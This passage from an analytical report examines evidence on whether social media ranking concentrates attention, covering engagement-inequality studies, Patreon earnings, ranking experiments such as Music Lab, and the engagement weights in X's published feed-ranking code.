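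Concentration does not depend on a feed built around following, since it also occurs on TikTok. Possible causes there include the platform's ranking, real differences in appeal, and users copying one another. Munger argues that the uneven performance of a single account's videos reflects the algorithm's central role. But those videos also differ in quality and timing, so some unevenness would appear under any ranking.

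### Stable inequality on X, YouTube and Gab

Random samples show inequality at one moment. To see how it changes, Pecile and colleagues used eight collections of dated posts. Four came from X and covered *Game of Thrones*, NASA, the COP26 climate summit and the war in Ukraine. Three came from YouTube and one from Gab, where moderation is looser. The smallest contained 319 YouTube channels and the largest about seven million X accounts.

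The researchers divided each collection of posts into five-day windows. For each window, they calculated the median number of likes, comments or reshares on each account's posts and measured how unequal those medians were across accounts. The distributions were almost always closer to a power law, in which a few accounts get far more engagement than the rest, than to an exponential, in which very large values are much rarer. The Gini coefficient of the medians' logarithms was often close to 1 and changed little from window to window.

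Pecile and colleagues tested for trends within that stability using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if every window is higher than all earlier ones and −1 if every window is lower. Likes became more concentrated in all four X collections, and the trend was statistically significant in three, with τ from 0.19 to 0.39. In the collection of YouTube channels covering current events, which runs from 2006 to 2024, likes became less concentrated (τ = −0.28). Kendall's τ measures how consistently something rises or falls, not how far, so the index may have changed only slightly despite these trends.

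The data are a poor test of the claim that inequality is structural, partly because of how they were collected. They mostly contain posts on a chosen topic, and Zheng and colleagues warn that keyword searches tend to return popular posts. Collecting by topic also captures only part of each account's activity. If a comedian with ten million followers posts once about COP26, a collection on that topic includes only that post.

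Using medians removes the posts that make attention so unequal. Suppose one account's five posts get 9, 10, 11, 12 and 100,000 likes, and another's get 9, 10, 11, 12 and 13. Both accounts have a median of 11, so the index treats them the same, although the first received more than 1,800 times as many likes. Pecile and colleagues chose medians to keep outliers from distorting the results, which makes sense for studying an account's usual reception. But on a platform where hits bring most of the views, a study of how attention is distributed has to explain the outliers too, because they account for much of it.

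Taking logarithms also changes what the Gini coefficient measures. For the five accounts in the earlier example, with 1, 1, 1, 2 and 95 views, the coefficient falls from 0.756 to 0.42. Differences among popular accounts shrink the most. The number of accounts at zero still moves the index towards 1. If no median exceeds one million, the index among accounts with a median of at least 1 cannot be higher than about 0.63. For the index to reach 0.95 across all accounts, at least 86% of them must have a median of zero. A value near 1 therefore mainly reflects how many accounts usually get no reaction to their posts, and is much less sensitive to how far the biggest accounts are ahead of the others.

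The study also does not compare feeds with and without ranking. Comparing the platforms with one another does not isolate the effect of ranking, because they also differ in moderation, size and topics.

### Patreon earnings as a measure of attention

Researchers can use earnings to compare several platforms on the same measure. Patreon, where creators sell subscriptions to extra content, does little to help them find an audience, so most subscribers discover a creator elsewhere, such as on YouTube or Instagram, and follow a link. In *"Rich-Get-Richer"?*, Strauss, Yang and Mazzucato (2025) therefore used Patreon earnings as a proxy for attention on other platforms.

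Strauss and colleagues bought the company's records for March of 2018, 2021 and 2024. They kept creators who earned more than $10 a month and listed only one social media platform, or none besides Patreon. They report a sample of 104,719 creators, but their breakdown by platform adds up to about 201,000 earnings records. The median creator on each platform made between $46 and $72 a month, and the highest earner made $211,321.

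To measure inequality, they fitted a power law to the earnings on each platform. In a power law, each tenfold increase in an earnings threshold divides the number of creators who reach it by the same factor, 10^(β − 1), where β is the exponent (distinct from α, the strength of feedback in the urn models). If β = 2 and 10,000 creators earn at least $100, then 1,000 earn at least $1,000 and 100 earn at least $10,000. If β = 3, only 100 earn at least $1,000 and only one earns at least $10,000. A lower exponent therefore means more inequality.

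The exponent can be turned into a top share. In a pure power law with β above 2, the average person above any threshold earns a fixed multiple of that threshold. The share of all earnings that goes to the top fraction p is then

share = p^((β − 2)/(β − 1))

For the top 1%, p = 0.01. With β = 3, the power is 1/2 and the share is 10%. With β = 2.1, the power is 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09, and the share is 66%. When β is close to 2, small changes in it therefore change the share a lot.

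| Platform, 2024 | Exponent β | Of those earning any given amount, how many earn ten times as much | Top 1% share in a pure power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 2.35 | 1 in 22 | 30% |
| Patreon only | 2.24 | 1 in 17 | 41% |
| Facebook | 1.94 | 1 in 8.7 | Depends on the number of creators |
| Twitch | 1.93 | 1 in 8.5 | Depends on the number of creators |
| Instagram | 1.84 | 1 in 6.9 | Depends on the number of creators |
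| YouTube | 1.80 | 1 in 6.3 | Depends on the number of creators |

The formula fails when β is 2 or less because the distribution's mean is infinite. Any real group has a finite mean, but the top 1%'s share rises as the group grows. If earnings followed a power law with β = 1.8 exactly, the top 1% would earn about 79% of the total among 10,000 creators and about 94% among a million.

Actual earnings at the top fall below the fitted curve. The power law for YouTube covers about 47% of its creators, or roughly 6,800 people in 2024. The fitted curves on the most unequal platforms start between $26 and $70 a month. Even with the lower starting point, and dividing 6,800 by 6.3 for each tenfold rise in earnings, the curve predicts about 1,080 creators above $260, 171 above $2,600, 27 above $26,000 and four above $260,000. But the highest-earning YouTube creator in any of the three years made $87,802.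 Strauss and colleagues acknowledge that on most platforms the very top is less concentrated than a pure power law predicts. An exponent of 1.8 therefore describes the distribution of earnings among small and middling creators but overstates the share that goes to the top.

The Twitter curve covers only the 5% of creators who earn at least $2,114 a month, so the 30% in the table is the share that the top 1% of those high earners would have. YouTube's exponent describes nearly half of all creators on that platform, so comparing the two exponents means comparing different groups.

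### Random and popularity-driven attention

Strauss and colleagues connect the exponent to ranking through a variant of preferential attachment. With probability γ, each new click goes to a creator picked at random. Otherwise, it goes to a creator picked with probability proportional to their existing clicks. They interpret γ as how much a platform's algorithm tries out unknown creators.

Suppose one creator joins and one click arrives at every step. After t steps there are t creators and about t clicks, so a creator who has x clicks gains more at the rate

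dx/dt = γ/t + (1 − γ)x/t

The first term is an equal share of the random clicks, and the second is a share of the rest in proportion to popularity. For a creator who joined at step j with no clicks, the solution is

x = γ/(1 − γ) × [(t/j)^(1 − γ) − 1]

The only thing that distinguishes creators in this equation is when they joined. To have a large number of clicks x, a creator must have joined so early that t/j is roughly proportional to x^(1/(1 − γ)). Creators join at a steady rate, so the fraction who joined by step j is j/t. The fraction with at least x clicks is therefore proportional to x^(−1/(1 − γ)). In a power law with exponent β, the same fraction is proportional to x^(−(β − 1)). Setting the two powers equal gives

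β = 1 + 1/(1 − γ)

In this model, the exponent β is 3 if half of all clicks are random and about 2.1 if a tenth are. Cutting the random share from 50% to 10% would therefore raise the top 1%'s share from 10% to roughly two thirds. As the random share γ approaches 0, β approaches 2.

The model's exponent cannot fall below 2, because γ, the share of clicks that go to random creators, cannot be negative. Yet the estimates for four of the six groups are below 2. Solving the equation gives γ = −0.25 for YouTube's exponent of 1.8 and γ = −0.19 for Instagram's 1.84. The model works for Twitter and for creators who use only Patreon, where 26% and 19% of clicks, respectively, go to random creators, but it fails on the platforms where Strauss and colleagues see the strongest rich-get-richer effect.

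Several things could produce an exponent below 2. Popular creators might gain attention more than in proportion to their popularity, or they might be more appealing. Viewers' willingness to pay might vary widely. Or the true curve might not be a power law, in which case a line fitted to its middle would have a misleading slope. This last explanation is probably at least part of the answer, given the missing top earners on YouTube.

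Even a better fit would not have shown that ranking was responsible, because in the model clicks go to popular creators with probability 1 − γ whether a feed promotes them, friends recommend them or they have more followers. The model does make one testable prediction, that the creators who joined first should earn the most, but Strauss and colleagues did not compare earnings with joining dates.

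### How well earnings track attention

Creators can hide their earnings on Patreon, and those with more paying subscribers do so more often. Leaving these creators out would have made earnings look too equal, so Strauss and colleagues estimated the missing amounts from each creator's number of paying and non-paying members, type of content and year. Earnings were missing from 34.5% of all records before they narrowed the sample. The estimates explain 78% of the variation in known earnings, which is good for such a simple method. However, their average error is about $81 a month, more than the median creator earns on any of the platforms. Because the earnings curve starts at $26, errors of that size could shift many creators from one part of the distribution to another.

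The sample is also atypical of each platform. Strauss and colleagues cite research that found crowdfunding links in only 2.55% of YouTube video descriptions, compared with 49% for links to other platforms. They dropped everyone who listed more than one social media account, which probably excluded many of the most successful creators, who have good reason to be on several platforms.

Earnings also depend on how many viewers pay and how much. An illustrator with 100,000 viewers might persuade 1% of them to pay $5 a month and earn $5,000, while a comedian with the same number of viewers might persuade 0.1% to pay $3 and earn $300. The kinds of content vary between platforms as well. In 2024, 58% of the Patreon creators on Twitter made adult material, compared with 12% on YouTube. Earnings were among the most unequal in animation and podcasts and among the least unequal in music, comics and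 writing, so the mix of content may explain part of the difference between platforms.

Data on views give the strongest reason to doubt that Patreon earnings closely track attention. Twitter looks like the most equal of the platforms in Patreon earnings. But in August 2021 the top 1% of Twitter authors had almost 80% of views, and Edelson, Haugen and McCoy found views to be more unequal on X than on YouTube. They compared individual posts and videos, while Strauss and colleagues compared creators, so the two rankings of platforms could both be right. Still, this reversal would be surprising if Patreon earnings tracked attention closely.

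Flawed earnings data can still show change over time if the flaws stay the same from year to year. Between 2018 and 2024, the exponents for YouTube, Instagram, Twitch and Facebook generally fell, meaning earnings became more concentrated. Strauss and colleagues suggest this happened because recommendations were replacing posts from followed accounts. Twitter's exponent rose after 2021.

The exponent fell most steeply on Instagram, from around 2.1 to 1.84, but this fall is also one of the least certain. The number of Instagram creators in the data grew from 414 in 2018 to 20,876 in 2024, so the first group was small and may have been unusual. Two other ways of estimating the 2024 exponent gave different results from the method that produced 1.84. Strauss and colleagues also advise caution because three years of data are too few to distinguish a steady trend from ordinary variation.

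### Why one study finds stability and the other growth

The two studies measured different parts of the distribution. Pecile and colleagues use a Gini coefficient calculated on logarithms, which can stay nearly flat while the leading accounts gain a much larger share of likes. Suppose that, in a group of 1,000 accounts, 900 usually get no likes on a post, 99 get 10, and one gets 1,000. If the leading account's usual total rises to 10,000 and the others stay the same, the top 1% share of these likes rises from 55% to 92%, but the Gini coefficient of the logarithms rises only from 0.902 to 0.903.

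Strauss and colleagues left out everyone who earned $10 or less, and the exponent describes only creators above the point where the power law begins. It can therefore fall without any change in the number of people who earn nothing. Inequality can grow among creators who have an audience while the large majority without one stays the same size.

The two studies also cover different lengths of time. The X collections last between four months and about a year, so a six-year shift towards recommendations would cause little change within any of them, and attention to a television series or a climate summit rises and falls for other reasons. The number of YouTube creators in the Patreon data also rose from 2,143 in 2018 to 14,457 in 2024, so part of the fall in the exponent could come from who joined Patreon, even if the audiences of existing creators had not changed.

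Both studies cover YouTube from 2018 to 2024, but they found opposite trends. Likes became slightly less concentrated among current-events channels over the longer period from 2006 to 2024, while Patreon earnings became more concentrated. News channels and creators who live on subscriptions are different groups, and neither likes nor earnings measure views directly. Repeating the random samples every year, which researchers can now do, would be the natural way to track the concentration of views on YouTube, but each sample would need far more than 10,000 videos to catch the hits that largely determine the top share of views.

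## Experiments that changed the order of songs and posts

Views and earnings on a platform show only one way events could have unfolded. Experimenters can observe several by offering the same choices to separate groups, and they can isolate the effect of ranking by changing the order of the choices for some groups.

### Music Lab's eight worlds

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes the best-known experiment of this kind. Between October 2004 and March 2005, 14,341 people visited a website called Music Lab. Most came from a site popular with American teenagers. Visitors saw a menu of 48 songs by little-known bands and could click on a song to play it. After rating it from one to five stars, they could download it for free.

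The website assigned a fifth of visitors at random to an independent group, which saw only the names of the bands and songs. It divided the rest among eight "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world. A song's share of downloads in the independent group was the measure of its quality, meaning its appeal to this audience when visitors could not copy one another.

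The researchers ran the experiment twice. In the first version, with 7,149 people, the songs appeared in a three-column grid, in a different random order for each visitor. In the second, with 7,192 people, they appeared in a single column. The eight worlds in this version listed songs from most to least downloaded, while the independent group still saw them in a random order.

In both versions, the Gini coefficient for downloads was higher in all eight worlds than in the independent group, and the ranked worlds were more unequal than the grid worlds. Chance accounts for some of the inequality, because a world of about 700 people produced only 17 to 21 downloads per song. To allow for this, Salganik and colleagues repeatedly split the independent group, which was twice as large as a world, into random halves and compared them with the worlds. A randomly chosen world was less unequal than a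 random half in fewer than 1% of comparisons for the grid and fewer than 0.1% for the ranked list.

The most downloaded songs also varied from world to world. The researchers measured this by comparing a song's share of downloads in each pair of worlds and averaging the differences. For example, if a song had 8% of downloads in one world and 2% in each of two others, the differences would be 6, 6 and 0 percentage points, and the average would be 4. The average difference across all songs was larger between worlds than between halves of the independent group, and it was larger still in worlds that ranked the songs.

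Quality still mattered, in that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other outcome was possible. The best songs' shares of downloads were the least predictable, because a good song could become one of several moderate successes or a runaway hit.

Salganik and colleagues treat the ranked list as a stronger form of social influence, but it gave popular songs a place at the top of the page as well as a high count. The typical visitor listened to only one song, and the average was under four, so many people may have tried whatever came first regardless of the counts. No version sorted songs by popularity and hid the counts, which would have separated the two effects. The visitors also differed, with 36% female in the first version and 74% in the second, though each version had its own independent group for comparison.

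### Whether good songs recover from a bad start

If early luck permanently decided the outcome, the order of songs in each world would not get closer to their order by quality as more people arrived. In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, van de Rijt (2019) tested this by splitting each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half. For each half, he calculated the rank correlation between popularity and quality, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Chance keeps the correlation below 1 even when people ignore popularity, so he also calculated the correlation expected if visitors had chosen on quality alone. The table shows his results averaged over the eight worlds.

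| Version of Music Lab | Earlier half | Later half | Later half if only quality mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid in random order | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| List ranked by downloads | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

Van de Rijt concludes that the correction was nearly complete by the end. That is fair for the grid, but in the ranked list the gap had closed by only about two thirds. In one of the eight ranked worlds, the correlation fell, and a song that did not do especially well elsewhere stayed ahead of the song that won in the other seven.

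Attention can also stay concentrated after songs return to the right order, because the best song can finish first with a much bigger lead than its appeal alone would have given it. The Gini coefficients in the worlds were fairly stable as more people took part, and stayed above those of the independent group.

Salganik and Watts (2008) ran a harsher test in *Leading the Herd Astray*, with 12,207 participants. In two worlds, they let downloads build up and then reversed the ranking. The most popular song swapped places and download counts with the least popular, the second with the 47th, and so on through 24 pairs.

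For most songs, the false popularity became partly real, as songs that had moved up gained downloads they would not otherwise have had. But van de Rijt found that the better songs were catching up. The inversion favoured the worse song in 20 of the 24 pairs, and the worse song's advantage shrank in all 20. Among the later half of the participants who arrived after the change, the song originally at the top beat its replacement by 75 downloads to 74 in one world and by 99 to 58 in the other.

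Both findings can be true at once. Suppose 30% of people would choose song A over song B without knowing how popular either is, and a false count gives A 90% of past downloads. If the next group splits evenly, the false count has raised A's share of new choices from 30% to 50%. But A's share of all downloads is now falling, so it looks less popular to each later group. An inferior song can keep its lead indefinitely only if its share of new choices is at least as high as its share of past choices. In the six earlier experiments van de Rijt reviewed, which included wine tasting and guessing games, popularity consistently influenced people less than that. He also ran a new experiment with seven either-or choices and many more participants, and the better option won in every trial.

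He explicitly assumes that people can find the unpopular option as easily as the popular one. This is true of two pictures side by side, and it was roughly true of 48 songs on one page, where even the bottom of the list had visitors because some people start from the end. A post ranked several thousandth in a feed has no such readers, so it cannot win anyone over, however good it is.

### Sorting by popularity with the votes hidden

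Lerman and Hogg (2014), in *Leveraging Position Bias to Improve Peer Recommendation*, ran the comparison that Music Lab lacked. They paid people 12 cents each to look through 100 science stories on one long page and recommend those they thought important. Participants could not see how many recommendations a story had or how the page was sorted, so they could not copy each other. Lerman and Hogg excluded people who recommended more than 20 stories, often very quickly. They analysed the choices of the remaining 1,518 participants, who made about nine recommendations each.

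Some participants saw the stories in a new random order. Others saw one fixed order or its reverse. A popularity order put the most recommended stories first. A recent-activity order moved a story to the top whenever somebody recommended it, much as Twitter then showed a post again when someone retweeted it. Lerman and Hogg ran the popularity and recent-activity orders twice each, with separate participants, to see whether the results would repeat.

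In the baseline condition, stories appeared in random order and each spent time in every part of the page, so differences in their votes reflected appeal, which varied by about a factor of four. Comparing votes across positions showed that a story at the top got about five times as much attention as one lower down.

Inequality was lowest in the random order and slightly higher in the recent-activity order. The fixed, reversed and popularity orders all produced much higher Gini coefficients. The baseline coefficient cannot have been very high, because it cannot exceed 0.33 if no story gets more than four times as many votes as another. It reaches 0.33 when a third of the stories get four times as many votes as each of the others. If a fivefold position effect always favoured the most appealing stories, the largest ratio would be 20 to 1 and the Gini coefficient could reach 0.63. These are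 upper limits calculated from the two ratios, but they show how much position could add to differences in appeal.

The popularity order almost stopped changing after about 50 people had taken part. By then the 100 stories had around 450 votes in total, an average of fewer than five each. These early readers had largely determined which stories later readers would see first, so the popularity order then worked much like the fixed one.

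The two runs of the popularity order had the same Gini coefficient, but different stories received the most votes. Among the most appealing quarter of stories, votes in one run did not detectably predict votes in the other. That quarter contained only 25 stories, so a weak relationship could have gone undetected, but the recent-activity order produced a clear correlation with the same number of stories.

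Lerman and Hogg's result changes the reading of Music Lab, because each of two causes turns out to be enough to raise inequality.

| Experiment | Order | Counts | Possible cause of added inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music Lab, grid | Random | Visible | Copying |
| Music Lab, ranked list | By popularity | Visible | Copying and position |
| Lerman and Hogg, popularity order | By popularity | Hidden | Position |

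Hogg and Lerman (2014) repeated part of their experiment with the votes visible to compare the strength of the two causes. *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals* used the fixed and recent-activity orders, with a random order and hidden votes as the control. According to a summary in *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (2019), the visible votes affected a story's popularity about half as much as its position or its content did.

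### Why the order freezes

In a list sorted by popularity, attention depends on a story's rank, so the top story gets the same boost whether it leads by one vote or a thousand. In the urn model, by contrast, every extra follower improves an account's chances.

Suppose two equally appealing stories are sorted by votes, and the one listed first gets 60% of new votes. Whichever story takes an early lead by chance will move towards 60% of the total and stay near there, because its advantage stops growing once it is first. Its rival becomes steadily less likely to overtake it, because chance can erase a lead of one vote but almost never erases a lead of a hundred.

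A less appealing story can stay in first place if the advantage of its position outweighs its lower appeal. With a fivefold position effect and a fourfold range of appeal, the least appealing story at the top could gain votes faster than the most appealing one far below it. A more appealing story can still climb one place at a time, because neighbouring places get similar attention. But climbing takes many votes, and social media posts usually have little time to collect them.

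Lerman and Hogg also found that sorting by popularity showed people more of the most appealing stories. A random order would, on average, put four of the 20 most appealing stories among the first 20 a person saw. Most people saw at least eight of them in the popularity order and fewer than eight in the recent-activity order. Sorting by popularity was less fair to stories of similar appeal, but a platform that wants people to return has a reason to accept that.

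### Ten Reddit posts in rotated order

In a more recent experiment with real social media posts, described in *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 American Reddit users screenshots of r/popular, a page of posts getting a lot of activity across Reddit. Each screenshot contained ten posts, and participants had two minutes to choose one to three they would like to read. They did this for three different sets of posts.

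The researchers rotated each set, so that the post in first place for one person was second for the next and tenth for another. This kept almost every post beside the same neighbours, which matters because a dull post may look better next to a duller one. Half the versions showed the numbers of upvotes and comments, and half hid them.

Posts in places six to ten had roughly 40% lower odds of selection than the same posts in first place. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 40% fall in odds means a smaller percentage fall in selections. Since each participant saw three screenshots, the raw counts imply that people chose the top post about 36% of the time and a post in the lower half about 23%, which is roughly a third less often.

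Moving a post from the lower half to the top raised its odds of selection by about two thirds. A participant's interest in the topic had a smaller effect, raising the odds by about 40%. Coming from a Reddit community the participant had listed as a favourite probably had a larger effect, about doubling the odds, but few participants saw such a post and the estimate is imprecise.

When asked how they had chosen, 94% of participants ticked the content of the post and only 4.6% ticked its position. Chan and colleagues describe the effect of position as implicit. But most participants may have been right about most of their choices. Making selections equal across the ten places would require moving only about 7% of them from the upper half to the lower. Position could have influenced more people than that, since some who felt drawn towards the top may have chosen a post there that they would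 have chosen anyway. Still, the result does not suggest that people clicked on the first post they saw and invented reasons afterwards.

In this experiment, a post's position affected whether participants picked it, but had no detectable effect on how relevant, trustworthy or well made they judged it to be.

The effect is far smaller than the fivefold difference among the 100 science stories, and the shorter list probably explains much of that. Participants spent about a minute on ten posts, enough time to read them all, whereas many people never look properly at the later items in a list of 100. Chan and colleagues suggest that comparing first place with fiftieth would show a stronger effect. Participants also had to choose at least one post and could not scroll on to something else, which pushed them to consider every post.

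Showing upvote and comment counts made no detectable difference. People may ignore such counts, but these also did little to distinguish the posts, since most already had tens of thousands of upvotes. The estimate was also very uncertain, compatible with anything from a 23% fall in the odds to a 63% rise.

### Free votes and donations

Copying may matter more when an item has few or no votes, because a single vote then makes a bigger difference to how popular it looks. To test this, researchers have given small head starts to randomly chosen real comments, campaigns and reviews.

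For *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) worked with a news site that resembled Reddit. Over five months they manipulated the ratings of 101,281 comments, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*. Some comments received one up-vote as soon as they appeared, some received one down-vote, and a control group received neither. The researchers assigned the votes at random, so differences in quality could not explain later differences between the groups.

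A single up-vote on a comment made further positive ratings 32% more likely and raised the final rating by 25% on average. Down-votes had no lasting effect. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* explains that comments with a down-vote attracted more down-votes but also more up-votes, as if readers wanted to make up for unfair treatment, and the two roughly cancelled out.

The 32% figure measures copying only if the vote changed nothing but the displayed score. On a site that sorts comments by score, one vote would also move a comment up the page, so readers would be responding to both its score and its position. The Music Lab grid gives cleaner evidence of copying because it showed songs in random order, so a song's position did not depend on its popularity.

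*Success Breeds Success up to a Point* (Healy, 2014) describes an experiment on four live websites in which Arnout van de Rijt and three colleagues gave randomly chosen recipients an early success. Larger gifts helped less than their size would suggest. On the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, the researchers made one donation to some new campaigns, four to others and none to the rest. Campaigns given four donations went on to collect 8.16 times as many as those given none, but only 1.91 times as many as those given one. The first donation therefore increased later donations about fourfold, and the next three together did not quite double them.

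Even that second difference was not statistically significant, so the extra three donations may have had no effect. If feedback were proportional, four donations would have attracted four times as many further donations as one. A ratio of 1.91 corresponds to a power α of about 0.5, well below the level at which a lead grows by itself. The gifts also did not change how many campaigns reached their funding goal.

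Product reviews on Epinions showed a similar pattern, but the effect was much weaker. Reviews that the researchers gave four positive ratings went on to collect 1.19 times as many more as reviews given none, and slightly fewer than reviews given one. Soong Moon Kang, one of the researchers, says in *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014) that the initial boost matters most and that help has much more effect on those who start with very little.

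Signatures on petitions are a partial exception. The 2014 experiment found no significant effect on the rate at which people signed. When van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues tried again with 400 petitions and a wider range of free signatures, the signing rate rose steadily with the number given. But the effect was small, and they suggest in *Success Breeds Success in Collective Political Behavior* that visible popularity may play only a minor part in a petition's success. The effect was also small in an earlier experiment by Margetts and colleagues, which van de Rijt reanalysed. People signed 62% of the time when a petition displayed fewer than 100 signatures and 67% of the time when it displayed more than a million.

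These results make it unlikely that the largest accounts stay far ahead because visible counts lead people to copy others' choices. A first like can matter a good deal, but once a post has 50,000 likes, another thousand should hardly persuade anyone. Software that sorts by likes would still put the post with the extra thousand first.

### From one shared list to personalised feeds

In nearly all of these experiments, early choices fed into one list that everyone in the group shared. In a personalised feed, early choices have less influence on what everyone else sees. Suppose ten readers each see the same ten posts and give the top post extra attention. If the same post is at the top for everyone, it gets all of that extra attention, but if each reader has a different post at the top, the posts share it equally and the position effect creates no concentration, however strong it is. How much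 position concentrates attention in a real feed depends on how often the same accounts appear near the top for different people, which none of these experiments measured.

The short lists, by contrast, may have led these experiments to understate the effect of ranking on a large platform. People choosing among ten, 48 or 100 items could find any of them with a little scrolling. On a large platform, a post that the first search leaves out gets no views from that reader, and a fivefold or one-third difference in attention is a poor guide to a loss that large. Salganik and colleagues expected that adding more songs to Music Lab would have made the results more unequal and less predictable.

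Every item in the experiments also started without an audience. Each Music Lab band had only one song and no fans among the visitors. On X or Instagram, a post that gets 50% more views because it was ranked first by luck can bring its account a much larger gain if it also attracts followers for the next post. Participants took part only once, so the results cannot show how such gains build up over years. The results also cannot show how much of a popular account's following came from its appeal. Researchers have studied that question with simulated users in models of creator quality and luck.

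## The ranking code published by Twitter and X

The popularity lists in those experiments moved an item up whenever people chose it. X's main feed instead ranks each post by how a particular viewer is predicted to respond to it. X is the only major social network that has published parts of its ranking code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). Anyone can search the published code for rules that explicitly favour popular accounts, and for places where popularity could affect ranking without such a rule.

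### Releases from 2023 to December 2026

Twitter first published its ranking code on 31 March 2023, five months after Elon Musk bought the company. In *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, the Knight First Amendment Institute calls this the first time a major platform had released its formula for predicted engagement. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, by ernests, lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply, and 75 for a reply that the post's author then engaged with. New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP) cites a figure of 27 for a reply, which may be a mix-up, since 13.5 is 27 times the weight of a like.

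The release, which Twitter posted on the website GitHub, left out the data and much of the model. The weights in the main code were placeholders set to zero, and the real values came from separate files. One critic, Dash, told Fortune (2023) that the release was "a political declaration in the form of a GitHub repo". A second release of Twitter's system followed in September 2025, and *Reference & Glossary*, by ernests, compares it with the first.

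In January 2026 X published a different system, built on the design of Grok, the language model from Musk's company xAI. The code listed 15 kinds of engagement but not their weights, and PPC Land found no trained model and nothing about how X ranks advertisements. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget that the code was a "redacted" version of the algorithm. Musk had promised a new release every four weeks, but the next major update came on 15 May, almost four months later, according to a walk-through by nisalrenuja (2026). According to X's notes, the update added code for advertisements and for analysing the content of posts, and a program that outsiders could run from start to finish.

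On 15 July, Musk promised to publish all of X's code after a security review and to let outsiders check that the running system matched it, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). The largest release so far followed on 13 August. Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026) reports that it included the working weights and the rules for filtering posts. The published code was 10 to 15 times larger than before, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* (2026).

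X has kept changing the system since. In October Musk said that X was developing models to better predict how long people will view a post and whether they will finish reading it, though IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) calls the effect on feeds uncertain. In early December Peter Mick, who posts summaries of each release, described an update to 211 files that included new weights (Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*). His summary is the only source for the December weights used here. The August weights are better established because several write-ups give the same numbers.

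### How X finds posts

Thunder, the component that supplies posts from accounts the viewer follows, keeps the last 48 hours of posts in memory, sorted by author, according to codepointer's *How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*.

Phoenix searches the rest of the platform for posts that resemble what the viewer has engaged with. One neural network turns the viewer's history into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each post. The software then measures how well the two lists match. Suppose each list had only two numbers, the first for football and the second for cooking. A viewer at (0.9, 0.1) and a football post at (0.8, 0.2) would have a match score of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. A cooking post at (0.1, 0.9) would score only 0.18 for the same viewer. Real lists are much longer, and their numbers rarely have such clear meanings.

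This calculation gives a footballer with ten million followers no extra points for having them. But the networks are trained on past reactions, and popular authors' posts supply far more of those.

The two searches together produce a few thousand candidates. A transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, then predicts how likely the viewer is to take each of dozens of actions on each post. It scores each candidate separately, so a newcomer's score does not fall because a celebrity posted at the same time. The newcomer can still lose a place in the feed, because only the 50 highest-scoring posts go through to the final checks and the viewer gets about 35, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post about the August code.

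### What the weights mean

The table compares the main weights from August, as listed in *X published the real rules of reach* (Foreground Digital, 2026), with those in Mick's December summary. The summary does not include figures for ordinary replies or reposts.

| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 | Weight, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 | 20 |
| Reply | 5 | – |
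| Sharing by direct message | 5 | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 | 4 |
| Repost | 1 | – |
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Click | 0.4 | 0.274 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| Choosing "not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 | −234 |

The formula multiplies each weight by the chance that this viewer will take a given action. It doesn't count the actions other people have already taken, so a post's 50,000 likes affect its score at this step only if they change the prediction. Many people misread the weights in August, and a claim spread that one report cancels out 468 likes because 234 is 468 times 0.5.

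The weights also depend on how common each action is. According to a comment in the code, rare actions need larger weights to affect the score at all. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, reports that copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like. This is the correct ratio of the weights, but it does not mean that X values one copied link as much as 40 likes.

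### Two posts scored for one viewer

Suppose a well-known comedian and an unknown one post equally good jokes. A viewer has followed the well-known comedian for years and often likes her posts, but doesn't follow the unknown one. The table scores both posts using the August weights and invented probabilities, and omits the other actions to keep the sum short.

| Action | Weight | Well-known comedian | Points | Unknown comedian | Points |
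|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 8% | 0.040 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 | 0.4% | 0.020 |
| Copying the link | 20 | 0.2% | 0.040 | 0.2% | 0.040 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.05% | −0.022 | 0.1% | −0.043 |
| Total | | | 0.118 | | 0.057 |

The well-known comedian's joke scores about twice as high, although the viewer is almost as likely to like the unknown comedian's. A one-in-a-thousand chance of "not interested" subtracts more from the unknown comedian's score than an 8% chance of a like adds. X then multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow by 0.75, which lowers the unknown comedian's score to 0.043.

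With Mick's December weights for likes and "not interested", and the other weights unchanged, the totals before this discount are 0.133 and 0.061, and the well-known comedian's lead hardly changes.

This sum does not include follower count. The well-known comedian's post scores higher because the model has years of evidence that this viewer enjoys her posts. The January code gives the model an identifier for each post's author, so it can learn how people react to a particular person as well as to a particular kind of joke. Millions of other viewers have a similar history with her, and hardly any have one with the unknown comedian, so she has the same advantage in their feeds.

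Her history with these viewers may reflect her talent, or may exist mainly because earlier versions of the feed kept showing them her posts. The prediction could be accurate either way.

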